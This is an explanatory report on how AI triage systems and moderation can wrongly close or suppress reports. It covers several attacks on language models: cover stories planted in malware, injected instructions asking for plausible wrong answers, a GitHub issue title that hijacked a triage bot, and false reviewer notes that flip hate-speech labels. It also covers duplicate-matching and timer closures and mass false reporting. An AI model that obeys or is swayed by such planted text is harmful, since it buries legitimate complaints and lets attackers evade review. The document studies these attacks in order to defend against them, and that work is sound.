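GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of the 35 Windows programs benign. But with the cover story added, GPT rated 71% of them below "malicious", usually as "suspicious", and Claude rated 43% below "malicious". Some of these may not be real downgrades, because Choi and colleagues started from the files that Gemini had rated malicious, and the other two models may have rated some of them lower even without the cover story. Both models also reported lower confidence in some verdicts that stayed the same.

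An attacker may only need to lower a file's rating by one step, from "malicious" to "suspicious". Analysts often review malicious files first, so if those take all day, the downgraded file waits until the next day and the malware can spread overnight. There is no wrongful closure in the records because the case is still open. A bug report moved from "critical" to "medium" could be delayed in the same way.

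### Instructions that ask for a plausible wrong answer

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that prompt injection is nearly solved, even though blunt orders failed in several of these experiments. Its October benchmark tests injected instructions that ask for something close to the model's real task.

Conventional tests often plant an instruction unrelated to the model's task, such as one to advertise a product when the model should be summarising a document. Gong and colleagues instead plant instructions to give the right kind of answer with an error in it. In one of their examples, a model writes a workshop announcement from planning notes, and the planted instruction is to move the starting time by an hour. The result still looks like a normal announcement.

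The study tested seven models on tasks such as answering questions from a document, summarising it and completing code. The prompt told the models that the document was untrusted. Each model faced three planted instructions per task, and an attack counted as successful if at least one produced the intended error and the model didn't make that error without it.

| Model | Unrelated request | Plausible wrong answer |
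|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% |

Meta-SecAlign was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, and the table suggests that it learned to resist one kind much better than the other. The pattern also held for agents, which use tools for tasks such as making payments. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the automated judgements they checked for the plausible wrong answers, so scoring errors can't explain gaps this large.

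Triage models routinely mark reports as "duplicate" or "not a security problem", so a wrongful closure with one of these labels looks like any other verdict. An operator that has tested its model only with outlandish instructions has therefore missed the most important cases, in which instructions lead the model to a plausible but wrong verdict.

But the benchmark includes no report triage, so its rates may not apply there. Canale's fixed instructions also asked for an ordinary verdict, and they almost always failed. This may be because a security alert already gives the model reasons for suspicion, so a line claiming innocence stands out in a way that a changed starting time in planning notes does not. Nobody has tested this directly. Every attack in the benchmark is an instruction, so it also leaves out cover stories.

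### Why treating text as data is not enough

A common defence is to tell the model to treat everything in a report as data and not to follow instructions found there. Canale's prompt did this for every field, and the cover stories still worked. The rule covers instructions but not whose statements the model should believe, so a model that uses "An engineer repaired the boiler on Tuesday" to judge a complaint is still following it.

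The model can't ignore such statements either, because many are true. Landlords do repair boilers, and engineers do use emergency access during outages, where the reason they write down helps distinguish them from intruders. A model that disbelieved every explanation would forward nearly every false alarm, and the operator would have little reason to use it.

Asking the model to be more sceptical helps only partly. Choi and colleagues repeated their Windows test after adding a few sentences to the prompt, which warned that the file's maker controlled the text inside it and told the model to verify any claims in that text about the file. The number of malware files judged benign fell from 29 of 35 to 15, or 43%. The model also had limited ways to verify the claims, because the software that prepared the summaries did not supply independently checked facts.

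Choi and colleagues propose giving the model the results of checks made by ordinary software. For example, if a file contains a claim that it comes from a well-known company, the software can check whether the file carries that company's valid digital signature and give the model the result separately from the claim. The model then doesn't have to guess from the wording whether the claim is true. Choi and colleagues did not build or test this defence.

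The same approach would work for other claims. If someone justifies emergency access by citing an outage, the incident log shows whether there was one. If they cite a maintenance ticket, the ticketing system shows whether it exists. The ticket's details must also match the access, because an intruder could cite a real ticket for unrelated work. The person making the claim must not be able to edit the record used to check it.

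Some evidence suggests that independent records help even when nobody supplies a cover story. When Canale removed the background information about employees and devices, the share of attacks that flash-lite's triage kept rather than dismissed fell from 30% to 21%, with the same number of false alarms. But the adaptive attacker succeeded even though the model had this information. Records protect only against claims they can confirm or contradict, and these covered matters such as job titles and working hours, while the winning stories relied on tickets and approvals that the model had no way to look up.

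Tsegai and colleagues went further and changed how the model reaches a decision. In their system, one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, and it can order another round of investigation. This system missed 3.1% of the attacks, while the best of the five ordinary designs missed 40.4% on the same alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, which was hardly excessive given that 18% of the alerts were attack-related.

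That test included no planted cover stories, so it shows only that the system makes fewer mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive it. A challenger that can look things up should be better at exposing a false story, but one that only rereads the story may accept it too. Much also depends on what the system does when a search finds nothing. If the explanation is an outage but the incident log doesn't show one, it remains unconfirmed and the alert should stay open. The ordinary designs tended to close alerts because a search had returned no results.

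### From security alerts to complaints from people

None of these experiments used complaints from the public, so applying their results to such complaints is an inference. The basic mechanism seems likely to carry over, because a model reading a complaint and a reply also has to choose between conflicting explanations, but how often misleading text would lead it to choose the wrong one is unknown.

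Complaints are easier targets in some respects. Canale's best defence was that each attack usually raised several alerts, some of them out of the attacker's reach, whereas a tenant with a broken boiler may file only one complaint. The accused party can also legitimately give its side of the story, with far more room than a file name offers. Worse, it often holds the relevant records. If a borrower says that a loan isn't theirs, the lender keeps the application form and the results of the identity check, so comparing its reply with those files may only repeat the original mistake.

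Unlike a security alert, though, a tenant can respond. The operator can send the landlord's account to the tenant and ask whether it is true before closing the case. This takes little effort and requires no access to anyone's records. But it depends on the tenant receiving the message, understanding it and replying in time, so silence is poor evidence that the boiler works. A company that lies in a signed reply also takes a legal risk that an anonymous intruder doesn't. Retrying is also harder because a company usually gets one reply per complaint, though a company that answers thousands of complaints could still learn which explanations lead to closure.

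A web search for incidents involving triage bots on GitHub found no real case in which planted text made a model close someone else's report. The search was narrow, and such a case would be hard to recognise because the report would be closed with a sensible reason attached, and the person who filed it might never learn that a model made the decision.

Attackers have used planted text for other purposes. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, someone put an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, and an AI triage bot carried it out. This let the attacker publish a tampered version of the coding tool Cline, and developers downloaded that version about 4,000 times. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a similar weakness in an example triage setup that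 many projects had copied, where the main danger was leaked data. Both cases show that outsiders can get text to a triage model by opening an issue, but neither involved suppressing a report.

The closest real attempt at suppression is a piece of malware called Skynet. Choi and colleagues report that the security company Check Point found it in 2025, and that it contained text meant to mislead any model that analysed it. The text was a plain instruction, and it failed. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, lists suppressed detections among the effects an intruder can seek by planting text in a company's logs. Seymour tested this on a real corporate monitoring system, so the evidence is closer to practice than a simulation, though the attacker was still a researcher.

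## Closure by duplicate matching, labels and timers

In some projects, software can also close a report without anyone deciding whether the problem in it is real. It may do so because the report resembles an earlier one, carries a certain label, or has had no comments for two weeks, none of which shows that the problem has gone away.

### How software decides that two reports match

A duplicate check first narrows thousands of earlier reports to a few candidates. One common method uses a language model to turn each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *GPTrace* (2025) applies this method to software crashes. Automated testing can produce thousands of inputs that crash a program, many because of the same bug, and GPTrace groups crashes whose technical records have similar embeddings.

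An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Software often compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. It multiplies the numbers in the same position, adds the results and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is (3×4 + 4×3) ÷ (5×5), or 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers.

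The operator then chooses how high a score counts as a match. René, in *I let the AI close duplicate GitHub issues*, describes a triage agent that looks for identical titles and for scores of at least 0.85 among the last 1,000 closed reports. A lower threshold groups separate bugs together, and a higher one misses real duplicates. No threshold avoids both errors, because the score measures how similar the descriptions are, not whether the causes match. Two people may complain that an app lost their photos when one had a failed upload and the other a hidden folder. Reports of the same flaw can also look different. Pearson and Russchen, in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, a HackerOne blog post, note that some researchers describe a flaw in one sentence while others send a multi-step demonstration.

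Two reports can also match a third without matching each other. Suppose the vectors of three reports point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The first and second have a cosine similarity of 0.87, as do the second and third, so both pairs pass a threshold of 0.85. But the first and third score only 0.5. If software closes the second report as a duplicate of the first, and then the third as a duplicate of the second, the third is linked to the first through the second. Fixing the bug in the first report may not fix the problem described in the third.

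Many systems therefore have a language model compare the candidates before deciding. *TianoForge* (2026), a triage system for the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads, asks a model whether any candidate describes the same issue as the new report. Other projects don't use vectors. The duplicate checker for Jan (2025), an open-source AI chat application, instructs five agents to search with different keywords and return at most three likely matches.

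Pearson and Russchen report that 80–95% of the recommendations from HackerOne's duplicate agent were accurate. HackerOne leaves the final decision to a person, so a wrong recommendation does little harm. At the same accuracy, software that acted on every recommendation would match 5 to 20 of every 100 reports to the wrong bug. René tried automatic closure for matches with a confidence above 0.95, but some of these were also wrong, and one led to a public argument. The agent now sorts matches into three confidence bands, and a person closes the reports.

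### Labels, inactivity and locks

In some projects, a label such as "needs more information" starts a countdown, and the report closes if the reporter doesn't answer in time. This is reasonable when nobody can investigate without the missing details, but less so when a model has asked for details the report already contains, or when the reporter is on holiday.

An inactivity timer can close a report even if no label fits it. People usually justify these timers by arguing that old reports often concern outdated software and make current problems harder to find. WooCommerce (2026), which makes software for online shops, gave a similar reason for closing old bug reports that nobody was working on, including some from 2018 to 2020. It also said AI tools had increased the number of submissions needing human review.

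These timers can close a report that is inactive because the operator ignored it. In the forum thread *GitHub issues being closed as "stale" after a period of inactivity*, a user of the web framework Rails complains that its tracker closes reports after three months even when a second person has reproduced the bug. To keep a report open, the user has to return every three months and say that the bug still exists. The user also suspects that closure causes duplicates, since people looking through the open reports won't find the closed one. Hernanz (2026) concedes in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* that the inactivity timer used by the developers of Next.js, another web framework, closed some reports they should have kept.

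Locking a closed report prevents further comments. Lock Threads, a GitHub tool that does this, waits 365 days by default. The Python web framework Flask waits only two weeks. According to the notes in its workflow file, *Lock inactive closed issues*, new reports with fresh examples are easier to answer than old discussions. Flask lets only people close reports, but where software closes them, a lock removes the reporter's simplest way to point out a mistake.

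### The Claude Code tracker

The public GitHub tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, combines duplicate matching, labels and timers. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, gathered the data and wrote the analysis at the request of azkore, a GitHub user. The analysis uses only public data, so it can't show what Anthropic tracks internally, handles through private support or fixes without announcement.

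By March 14, 2026, users had filed 32,769 reports in about 13 months, and about 5,978 were still open. Roughly 2,000 more arrived each week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each new report for duplicates and posted a comment listing possible matches. A daily job closed the report three days later unless the report's author had given that comment a thumbs-down. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled each new report, but its instructions did not allow it to comment. Another job looked for inactive reports and expired labels twice a day, and a third locked reports seven days after closure.

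| Label | Closed reports with this label | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| duplicate | 10,069 | 3 days |
| autoclose | 5,502 | 14 days |
| stale | 3,147 | 28 days (14 without activity before the label, 14 more before closure) |
| invalid | 918 | 3 days |
| needs-info | 15 | 7 days |
| needs-repro (steps to reproduce the bug) | 11 | 7 days |

In the analysis, bots made an estimated 49% to 71% of the 26,792 closures. The lower figure counts only the 13,216 closures (49.3%) labeled "duplicate" or "stale". The upper figure also counts those labeled "autoclose" or "invalid", for a total of 19,032 (71%) after subtracting about 604 reports with more than one of these labels.

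Both figures depend on inferring who closed each report from its label, because checking the account behind each closure would have exceeded GitHub's limits on data requests for one session. According to the analysis, some authors closed their own reports after a bot called them invalid, but the upper figure is preferable because bots handled the "autoclose" closures from start to finish in spot checks. But authors can also close their own reports after a bot points out a duplicate, so even 49% may be slightly too high.

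The range also doesn't show how many closures were wrongful. Many of the 10,069 reports labelled "duplicate" probably were duplicates, and closing them would have helped the developers as long as a good report of each bug stayed open.

### How one bug can keep closing reports

The analysis describes a cycle in which no good report stays open. Suppose Ana reports on March 1 that Claude Code forgets the names she gives her saved sessions. The duplicate checker finds an older, unfixed report of the same bug and comments on hers. Ana doesn't respond, so the daily job closes her report on March 4, and it is locked on March 11.

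On March 12, Ben encounters the same bug. He can't add his evidence to Ana's locked report, so he files a new one with exact steps to reproduce the bug. The checker matches it to Ana's. Ben's report closes on March 15 and locks on March 22, and the next person's report can then match Ben's.

If the older report that matched Ana's is still open, the developers can still find the bug. But Ana and Ben commented elsewhere, so the older report looks inactive. It can be marked stale after 14 days and closed after another 14. After that, each new report is closed because it resembles one that is already closed, which leaves the developers with no open report of the bug.

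The bug in the invented example of Ana and Ben is real. Claude Code saved a session's name in a file but later read only the end of that file, so the name disappeared from the menu after a few more exchanges. The analysis lists 12 reports of this and closely related bugs, none with a comment from known Anthropic staff. Seven had closed by March 14, four of them as duplicates and one as stale.

The other five reports were still open, so the complaint had not been lost. The analysis doesn't show which earlier report each duplicate had matched, but the 12 reports show how evidence becomes scattered. On February 6, someone posted a detailed diagnosis in a report that later closed. On March 11, another user posted a new diagnosis of the same fault in a different report. If both diagnoses had been in one place, the second user might not have had to repeat the work, and a developer would have had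 one well-supported report to read.

A related report that gathered several complaints about lost sessions got a better response. It had 45 thumbs-up, and on February 25 an Anthropic engineer replied and promised to raise the problems with the team. The analysis found no public follow-up by mid-March.

### What the tracker's own files show

Copies of Anthropic's files from around May 2026 confirm most of the timers: three days for "invalid", seven for "needs-info" and "needs-repro", and 14 for "stale" and "autoclose". The analysis lists the duplicate countdown in the same file as these timers, but it is not there because a separate job handles duplicates.

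The Anthropic script that closes expired reports skips any with at least 10 thumbs-up and any that a person has commented on since the label appeared. It has no exemption for security or safety reports. It marks each closed report "not planned", although nobody has made that decision. The LiteLLM malware warning had the same status. The script also posts a message inviting the reporter to open a new report if the problem persists, and that report then goes through duplicate matching again.

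The protection for reports with human replies is fairly recent. According to Anthropic's change notes, the script had been closing reports even after users answered the inactivity warning. To fix this, Anthropic made the script check for such replies and instructed the triage bot to remove the "stale" label when a person comments. It also extended the 10-vote exemption, which had covered only feature requests, to all reports. Another change added an explanation when a countdown starts. Before that, people who filed reports saw only a new label and, days later, a closing message.

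Both changes date from about mid-February 2026, a month before the analysis, judging by their numbers in GitHub's sequence. The analysis therefore describes the improved rules, but its totals include closures made under the old ones.

The fix does not cover the separate duplicate job. A script of the same name from OrcaSlicer, a program that prepares models for 3D printing, shows how such a job might work. It looks for a bot comment listing possible duplicates, waits three days, and checks whether anyone has commented since or the author has objected. If not, it closes the new report as a duplicate of the first report number in the bot's comment. It never checks whether the older report is still open or anyone fixed the bug.

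OrcaSlicer's script also replaces all of the report's labels with "duplicate", so a search for closed security reports would no longer find it. Anthropic's version may differ on any of these points. OrcaSlicer's script closes a report with a "possible" match if its author stays silent for three days, without any further confirmation of the match.

Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the analysis. Good First Issue's *anthropics/claude-code*, a listing for would-be contributors, shows that the tracker was still using many of the same labels in autumn 2026, when its numbering had passed 104,800. One open report about security had both the "needs-info" and "needs-repro" labels. Under the May rules, it would close after a week unless someone commented or enough people voted for it.

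Security researchers can also report flaws to Anthropic through HackerOne, where a wrong label can have the same effect. On February 12, 2026, the security company Tenable (2026) reported that an attacker could run commands in projects using Anthropic's Claude Code action, a tool for running Claude on GitHub, and access their secret keys. The next day, a HackerOne bot classed the report as "informative", labeling the problem a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report that day and later fixed the flaw. No attacker caused this wrongful closure, and it lasted less than a day because a professional security company was following the report, whereas a first-time reporter might have accepted the bot's decision.

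A duplicate label is harder to challenge when the other report is private. In April 2026 a researcher named Guan reported a hole in the sandbox that limits what Claude Code can reach. The report was closed as a duplicate of an internal finding that Anthropic said it had already patched, according to The Register's *Even Claude agrees*. Guan accepts the timeline but says it is "not the core issue". Nothing suggests the label was wrong, but an outsider can't read an internal finding to check whether it covers the whole report. Outsiders have to trust the operator, which in this case is judging a complaint about its own product.

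### How someone could bury a report this way

No one is known to have used duplicate matching or a timer to suppress another person's report, and none of the experiments in misleading triage models tested this. The attacker in the LiteLLM case closed the warning directly with a stolen account. The following is inferred from how the rules work.

A person who expects others to report a problem could file a vague report first. If the system always keeps the oldest report as the main one, it would close later, more precise reports as duplicates of it. How serious the problem looked would then depend on the vague report. The person who filed it could also ignore requests for details until a timer closed it, leaving no report open. Under the Claude Code rules, a comment made after the countdown began, or 10 thumbs-up, would stop the timer. The duplicate checker points later reporters to the vague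 report three days before their own reports close, but they may not comment there, and too few may vote.

This plan would be risky because the attacker has to know about the problem before other people report it, and even a vague report might lead a curious developer to the bug. Honest researchers also have a reason to submit early and fill in the details later when a bounty goes only to the first person to report a flaw. An operator that finds several good reports closed as duplicates of a thin one therefore can't assume bad intent.

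The other possibility is to influence a label. GitHub's *Marking issues or pull requests as a duplicate* explains that the formal "marked as duplicate" entry appears only if the person making it has permission to change the project. Outsiders can still comment, though, and TianoForge's model reads the comments. It classes a report as invalid if, for example, the software is working as designed, so a false comment saying this could get a legitimate report labeled invalid. TianoForge tells its model to treat doubtful reports as valid, which helps if the comment only creates doubt, but not if the model accepts the comment as true.

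A false label matters more when it starts a short countdown to closure. In the Claude Code tracker, a report labeled "invalid" can close in three days, while one that people ignore takes 28. An attacker would need to deceive the model only once. The timer would then close the report, and the closure would look like thousands of others.

### Safeguards

The most useful change is to treat a duplicate as more evidence about a bug. When software matches two reports, it can copy the new steps, software versions and error messages into the main report, tell both authors, and only then close one. The operator should keep the clearest report as the main one, even if it is not the oldest. This would have put both diagnoses of the Claude Code session bug in one place, and it would prevent anyone from using a vague early report to get later ones closed and their details lost.

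The procedure in *openclaw github dedupe*, written for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, already has some of these features. It keeps one main report open, compares the root causes and scope of reports, and has separate outcomes for related reports that should stay open and uncertain cases that need human review.

Software should also never close a report because it matches one that was closed without a fix. Instead, the system can reopen the old report and add the new evidence, or leave the new report open. Either option breaks the cycle that Ana and Ben were caught in. Matching only against open reports would also break it, but would lose information about earlier fixes. If the new report matches a bug that the developers have fixed, the bug may be back. One user said that a Claude Code release on February 23 fixed the session names and that another release about three hours later broke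 them again. A checker that closed reports of the second problem as already solved would have hidden the new fault.

Before acting on a match, the operator can ask the reporter or a staff member to judge it. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) describes a feature that shows people up to three similar reports while they are still writing. They can read those or submit anyway, and the feature doesn't close any reports. This works well when the earlier report is easy to understand, though a hesitant newcomer may give up too soon. A staff member can also check each match. HackerOne's analysts take a median of 62 seconds per report with the agent's help, according to Pearson and Russchen. At that speed, checking all 2,000 weekly Claude Code reports would take about 35 hours, roughly one full-time job. Comparing less structured reports might take longer, but a large company could still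 afford it, though a volunteer project might not.

Counting the people affected by each bug helps important problems stand out, but only if the count covers all duplicates. Suppose four reports of one bug each have six thumbs-up, all from different people. None reaches the 10 votes that stop Anthropic's timers, but a combined count of 24 would. GitLab's *Healthy Backlog Initiative* includes the number of customer comments in a score used to set priorities. Such a count should only raise a report's priority, because a serious flaw may have just one reporter, and fake accounts can inflate the count for a popular one.

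People also need a way to get closed reports reopened. Zed, a code editor, asks the author of an inactive bug report to confirm that the bug still occurs. If the report closes anyway, a later comment with the current version number is enough to have it reopened. GitLab's plan also adds a label to reopened reports so that they don't close again for the same reason. Neither approach works if the report is locked and people can't comment on it. An operator that wants to keep old discussions short can lock only the reports that a person has judged, so that people can still comment on those that were closed automatically.

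Reports about security or safety should be exempt from timers. Rocket.Chat's *GitHub Issues* shows a simple way to do this. The messaging company's inactivity bot marks reports as stale after 60 days and closes them a week later, but skips any with a security label. Someone still has to apply the label, and the people who most need the exemption may not know they have found a security problem. A first-time user may report only that a program sent a strange message or opened the wrong file. A person should therefore check for possible harm before any countdown starts. The exemption should also cover closure as a duplicate, which can happen in three days.

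## Mass false reports and scores for reporters

A social media platform may remove a post because many people have reported it, whereas a bug tracker may close a report because it resembles many others. Mass reporting exploits the platform's response to volume by directing many coordinated or automated false reports at one person or item. Unlike flooding, it works only if the operator acts on the false reports.

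### When the number of reports decides

Platforms have good reason to look at the number of reports. They can't check every post, and one that hundreds of people report is more likely to be harmful than one that nobody has reported. Problems begin when a high count is enough to get a post removed or an account locked.

Suppose a platform hides every post that 50 people report. A harmless post that reaches 100,000 people will disappear if one viewer in 2,000 reports it, whether by mistake or out of dislike for the author. A cruel post about a schoolgirl will stay up if only 30 classmates can see it, even if all of them report it. Both mistakes can happen without an attacker, and an attacker needs only 50 accounts to hide a post.

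The number of reports can also influence human moderators. A moderator who opens a post with 200 reports already expects to find a violation. If the operator later trains a model on past removals, the model may also learn from the mistaken removals the campaign caused.

Suppose a patient posts that a clinic reused needles, and three other patients reply that they saw the same thing. If the clinic gets the post removed with false reports, the replies disappear too. If none of the four has complained anywhere else, their complaints are lost. Suspending the patient's account would also remove earlier posts and make it harder for the patient to tell people what happened. Someone facing harassment may lose the account they would use to report it.

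### Documented campaigns

The most detailed account from the inside comes from a county-level office of China's internet regulator, where researchers spent three months in the summer of 2022. The office had seven regular employees for a district of more than half a million people. It could not order platforms to delete anything. The staff saved the office's contacts at higher levels for serious cases and otherwise used the same report button as any other user.

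They ran a chat group of nearly 100 people, most of them civil servants on loan from other offices, who reported the same post within a short time. The group mainly reported complaints about local problems, but also jokes about the new mayor's clothes and videos of teenagers smoking at school. In one week it targeted 301 posts, and the platforms removed 286 of them, or 95%. One officer said the reason given in the report hardly mattered if enough people reported at once.

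The office compiled the 95% figure itself, and the officer was guessing about systems whose workings nobody there could see. The researchers also had no comparable posts that the group had left alone. But so many of the targets were trivial that the platforms would otherwise probably have left most of them up. This is deliberate suppression, observed as it happened, although it is unclear how many of the removals were automatic.

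Other campaigns are commercial. *The Insta-mafia* (Kayser-Bril, 2021), an investigation for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, followed a few dozen teenagers, apparently mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used simple software to report Instagram users hundreds of times. A 16-year-old member said that after Facebook suspended an account, he convinced the company that it was his and sold it for $20 to $50. One target was a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers, whom Kayser-Bril contacted after seeing her username in the group's chat. Her account disappeared two days after they spoke.

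These teenagers wanted accounts to sell, so any silencing was a side effect. A second group, in Pakistan, sold a mass-reporting tool for $10 and circulated lists of people to report. Kayser-Bril counted about 400 targets in forty countries, including journalists, feminists, atheists and members of the Ahmadiyya religious movement. The lists don't prove that everyone on them was attacked. An atheist in Belfast who was on one said Facebook had blocked hundreds of his posts over seven years, but he couldn't find out whether this group was responsible.

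Facebook told Kayser-Bril that it had invested heavily in detecting coordinated and automated reports. The victims he interviewed all said the official ways to contest a decision were useless. A publisher of feminist books in Norway got her posts and accounts back only through personal contacts at the company. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, heard similar accounts from social media creators who had experienced mass reporting. The attacks restricted their access to the platform's support and left them few other ways to get help. Interviews with victims can't show how common these attacks are, but they suggest that an appeal page does little for victims if no one reads their appeals.

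Meta's disclosures confirm that some campaigns are political. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, described a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government. It relied mainly on real accounts and duplicates of them, so removing accounts of invented people would have missed much of it. Meta also removed a network in Russia that repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for fictitious violations (Meta, 2022). Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) described another network in Indonesia. It had about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages, according to Social Media Today, and mostly targeted people in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community.

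Gleicher does not say how many of the Vietnamese complaints succeeded, and only Meta could know. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has sections on fraud, influence operations, terrorist groups and spyware, but none on mass reporting. Such campaigns may have become rarer, or Meta may no longer give them their own section.

A case from Albania suggests that mass false reporting continues. *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, a press release of August 31, 2026 from the advocacy group Repro Uncensored, describes dozens of cases in which platforms removed posts or restricted or disabled accounts. The accounts covered protests that began in May against a €1.4 billion luxury development on a protected coast. Most cases appeared to involve coordinated copyright reports, and some accounts received several within minutes. According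 to the group's founder, one person who filed such reports admitted being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts.

A platform that ignores a valid copyright claim may become liable, which gives it a reason to remove content first and check later. A campaign that alleges copyright infringement may therefore need far fewer reports than one that alleges spam. The Albanian evidence comes from a group campaigning for the people affected, and the admission covers only one person, but other organisations share the concern. Press-freedom groups issued their own appeal over Albania in the European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* (2026). The Global Investigative Journalism Network's online seminar announcement, *Silencing Journalists Online*, describes fake copyright complaints as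 an emerging form of censorship worldwide.

### Most reports are probably honest

Most reports may be valid despite these campaigns. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) examined 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013 on Yahoo Answers, a site where people answered each other's questions. Users could file unlimited reports, with no penalty for false ones. Even so, the number of reports a user filed was closely correlated with the number that inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for reports about questions and 0.92 for those about answers.

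Kayes and colleagues conclude that users generally didn't abuse the system, but the correlations support this less strongly than they seem to. If inspectors had upheld exactly half of every user's reports, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, even though half the reports were wrong. The figures make it unlikely that many of the heaviest reporters were nearly always wrong, but they can't rule out small campaigns, since 1,000 false reports would have been only 0.01% of the sample.

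Organisers also had little to gain on Yahoo Answers, because a person checked each report before deleting anything. Even with this check, about 97% of the questions and answers that Yahoo deleted after reports were removed on the day they appeared. A platform that removes posts automatically may attract more false reports, so Yahoo's record is weak evidence of how people would behave there.

In the same data, even valid reports are a poor guide to which accounts deserve suspension. Yahoo had suspended only about half of the 1% of users with the most reports against them, and about 40% of suspended users had never received a report. People who posted more received more valid reports, so a suspension threshold based on the total would catch many prolific users whose posts were mostly fine.

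### False feedback from a reviewer

Human review protects against false reports only if the reviewer is honest and the system handles the reviewer's opinion sensibly. In some moderation systems, a model judges a post, a reviewer comments, and the model then judges the post again. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the comment is false.

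The procedure has two rounds. First, the model labels a post hateful or normal. Then it receives the same post, its earlier label, and a note supporting the wrong label, supposedly from a trained human annotator, and labels the post again. Some notes contain only the disagreement, while others add a misleading reason, a distorted rule about what counts as hateful, or both.

On one dataset of social media posts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right 83.9% of the time before it saw a note. A note that simply disagreed lowered this to 80.5%, one with a distorted rule to 72.2%, one with a misleading reason to 71.3%, and one with both to 63.4%. GPT-5.1 had also drafted the misleading reasons, which people then checked, so a dishonest reviewer would not need much skill to produce similar ones.

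The table shows how often each model was right on this dataset, before any note and after a note combining a false rule with a false reason.

| Model | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after | Harmless posts, before | Harmless posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 56% | 90% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 64% | 80% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 | 83% | 34% | 89% | 41% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65% | 60% | 91% | 30% |
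| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 38% | 67% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 1% | 71% | 8% |

With only two possible labels, a model guessing at random would be right half the time. A result far below 50% means the model was mostly following the note.

Gemini, Gemma and Qwen were much more prone to label harmless posts hateful than to label hateful posts harmless. Llama showed the reverse pattern, and GPT-5.1 and Claude were about equally vulnerable to both errors. On a second dataset, which had more veiled and indirect hate, GPT-5.1 also leaned towards labelling harmless posts hateful. The four models in the main experiment (GPT-5.1, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen) lost an average of 70% of their accuracy on that dataset's harmless posts but only 23% on its hateful ones.

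The direction of the error matters because different attackers want different mistakes. Someone trying to silence a critic wants the model to flag a harmless post, while someone protecting an abuser wants it to clear a hateful one, which would lead to the victim's report being wrongly closed. An operator that measures only overall accuracy could choose a model prone to the errors that people targeting its users want.

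After GPT-5.1 had seen one false note, a neutral request to reconsider lowered its accuracy further. The models also followed correct notes. Qwen's accuracy on the first dataset rose from 76% to 97% with an honest annotator and fell to 22% with a lying one. Ignoring reviewers would therefore protect the models from false notes, but they would also lose useful corrections.

Lu and colleagues tested three defences on Gemma and Qwen, and each helped only partly. Telling Qwen to recheck its answer and ignore any instructions in the note raised its accuracy from 22% to 28%. Telling it to ignore the annotator's opinion entirely raised accuracy to 44%, still far below the original 76%. The same instruction raised Gemma's accuracy by only about two points.

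The third defence put a note arguing for the correct label before the false one. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 54%, but mainly because it now called nearly everything hateful. It was right about almost all of the hateful posts but only 8% of the harmless ones. An operator also couldn't write the correct note without already knowing the answer. A better defence may be to have a second reviewer judge the post without seeing the first reviewer's opinion, but the experiment didn't test this.

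This suppression has been shown only in an experiment, and the attacker needs unusual access. A corrupt contractor or someone with a stolen reviewer account would have that access, but an ordinary user would have it only if the system presented reporters' comments as expert opinions. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 also all have successors, which may resist better. A model told "200 users say this is hateful" might respond similarly, but Lu and colleagues tested only notes from supposed annotators.

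### How a reporter score works

An operator can make mass reporting harder by weighting each person's reports with a reporter score, which is based on how the operator judged their past reports. The simplest score is the share upheld, but this ranks someone whose only report was upheld (100%) above someone with 180 upheld out of 200 (90%).

A simple Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting every account with one imaginary upheld report and one imaginary rejected report:

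score = (upheld reports + 1) ÷ (judged reports + 2)

A person with 18 of 20 reports upheld has a score of 19/22, or 0.86. A new account starts at 1/2, or 0.5. One upheld report out of one gives 0.67, and 180 out of 200 gives 0.90, so the two imaginary reports, one upheld and one rejected, matter less as real ones accumulate. The score is the reporter's expected accuracy if every accuracy from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before any reports came in.

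Software can combine reports from several people by first turning each reporter's score into odds, which are the chance that the reporter is right divided by the chance that the reporter is wrong. A score of 0.86 gives odds of 19 to 3, or about 6 to 1. A new account has odds of 1 to 1, so its report doesn't change the estimate.

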